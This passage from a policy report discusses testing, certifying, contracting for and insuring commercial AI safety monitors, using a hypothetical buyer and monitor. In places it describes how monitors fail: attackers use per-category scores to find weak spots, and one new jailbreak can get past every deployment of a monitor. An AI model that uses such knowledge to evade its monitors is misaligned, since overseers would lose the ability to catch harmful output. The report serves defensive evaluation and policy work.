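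A scheme could let urgent updates go out immediately with provisional status and test them afterwards. It could also run a small test every day. Suppose a faulty release cuts the detection rate from 95% to 80%. If the laboratory tested the monitor on 100 new harmful messages each day, the monitor would miss 20 on average instead of 5, so the laboratory would probably notice on the first day. A full test on one random day each month would have only a one-in-six chance of catching a fault that lasts five days. The daily test couldn't detect small losses or replace skilled attackers, but buyers could use its results to judge when an earlier certificate no longer deserves much weight.

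Another objection is that test reports help attackers. Even if a report leaves out the successful prompts, a low score for one kind of attack shows attackers where to start. Testers can send the details only to the vendor at first, publish broad results and give serious buyers the category scores under a confidentiality agreement. But secrecy keeps outside researchers from checking the results. It also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can download some monitors and buy access to others, then run their own tests.

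Researchers need protection as well, since the terms of some commercial monitors restrict adversarial testing. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from legal action if they follow agreed practices. A vendor could offer this protection without waiting for a law, by publishing its own permission for testing and stating what testers may do with the results.

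### Contracts, liability and insurance

Until a certificate exists, Acme can try to put the important promises in its contract. A useful promise would be that each version of Harbour Screen will flag at least 93% of harmful messages from a hidden set, with a false-positive rate of no more than 0.5% on Acme's harmless traffic. If a version fails, Acme could leave without penalty and recover part of its fee.

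A larger hidden set makes this fairer. With 200 harmful messages, a monitor whose true detection rate is 95% would score below 93% by chance about 8% of the time. With 1,000, that would happen about 0.2% of the time, and a monitor whose true rate had fallen to 90% would almost certainly fail. Harbourgate might reasonably ask for the larger set, and for a neutral person to settle disputed labels.

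Contract terms rarely cover a buyer's full loss after a disaster. Suppose Acme pays Harbourgate $60,000 a year, and Harbourgate limits its liability to one year's fees. A breach that costs $2 million would leave Acme with at least 97% of the loss. Even under a more generous contract, a small vendor may be unable to pay more. Large customers can negotiate higher limits, but small customers usually have to accept the standard terms.

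Advertising law also gives vendors a reason to test their monitors before making claims about accuracy. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Its order bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. A monitor vendor that advertises a detection rate could likewise have to support it with evidence, although a vendor that gives no figure would avoid this requirement.

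A new European product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. Only individuals can claim, and the harm has to be an injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. If Harbour Screen misses an attack and Acme loses sales, Acme can't claim under the directive. A customer whose details are stolen might also have no claim, unless the theft leads to one of the listed harms.

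Insurers could demand better evidence than the law does because they pay for losses when that evidence is wrong. Tech Monitor gives the example of Lloyd's Register, whose first classification of ships in 1764 helped merchants choose a vessel and insurers set premiums. The website AgentCertified describes a similar link in AIUC's insurance model, in which cover begins only after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and the price depends on the audit. An insurer has a much stronger interest in strict testing if it bears the losses than if it only earns commission on the policies.

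Acme's figures show why an insurer might pay for a test. The company expects 0.6 successful thefts a year, or up to 1.8 after allowing for chance. If each theft costs $100,000, the expected yearly loss is $60,000, but a cautious insurer might price for a loss of $180,000. If further tests brought the upper figure down to 1.0 thefts, the insurer could price for $80,000 less, a reduction of more than twice the price of the three testers.

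However, buyers can't assume that their insurance covers AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, so that companies know what their policies cover. Acme should ask its insurer in writing whether a theft through the assistant counts as a cyber loss, an AI loss or neither.

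Insurers also have to account for correlated failure. Suppose 500 insured shops each have a 1% chance of a major loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims and will almost never see more than 15. If all the shops use Harbour Screen and one new jailbreak causes every loss, the expected number is still five, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of 500 claims at once. An insurer that can't pay that many claims may limit how many customers of one monitor it accepts. To set that limit sensibly, it needs to know which base model each monitor uses, which many vendors don't disclose.
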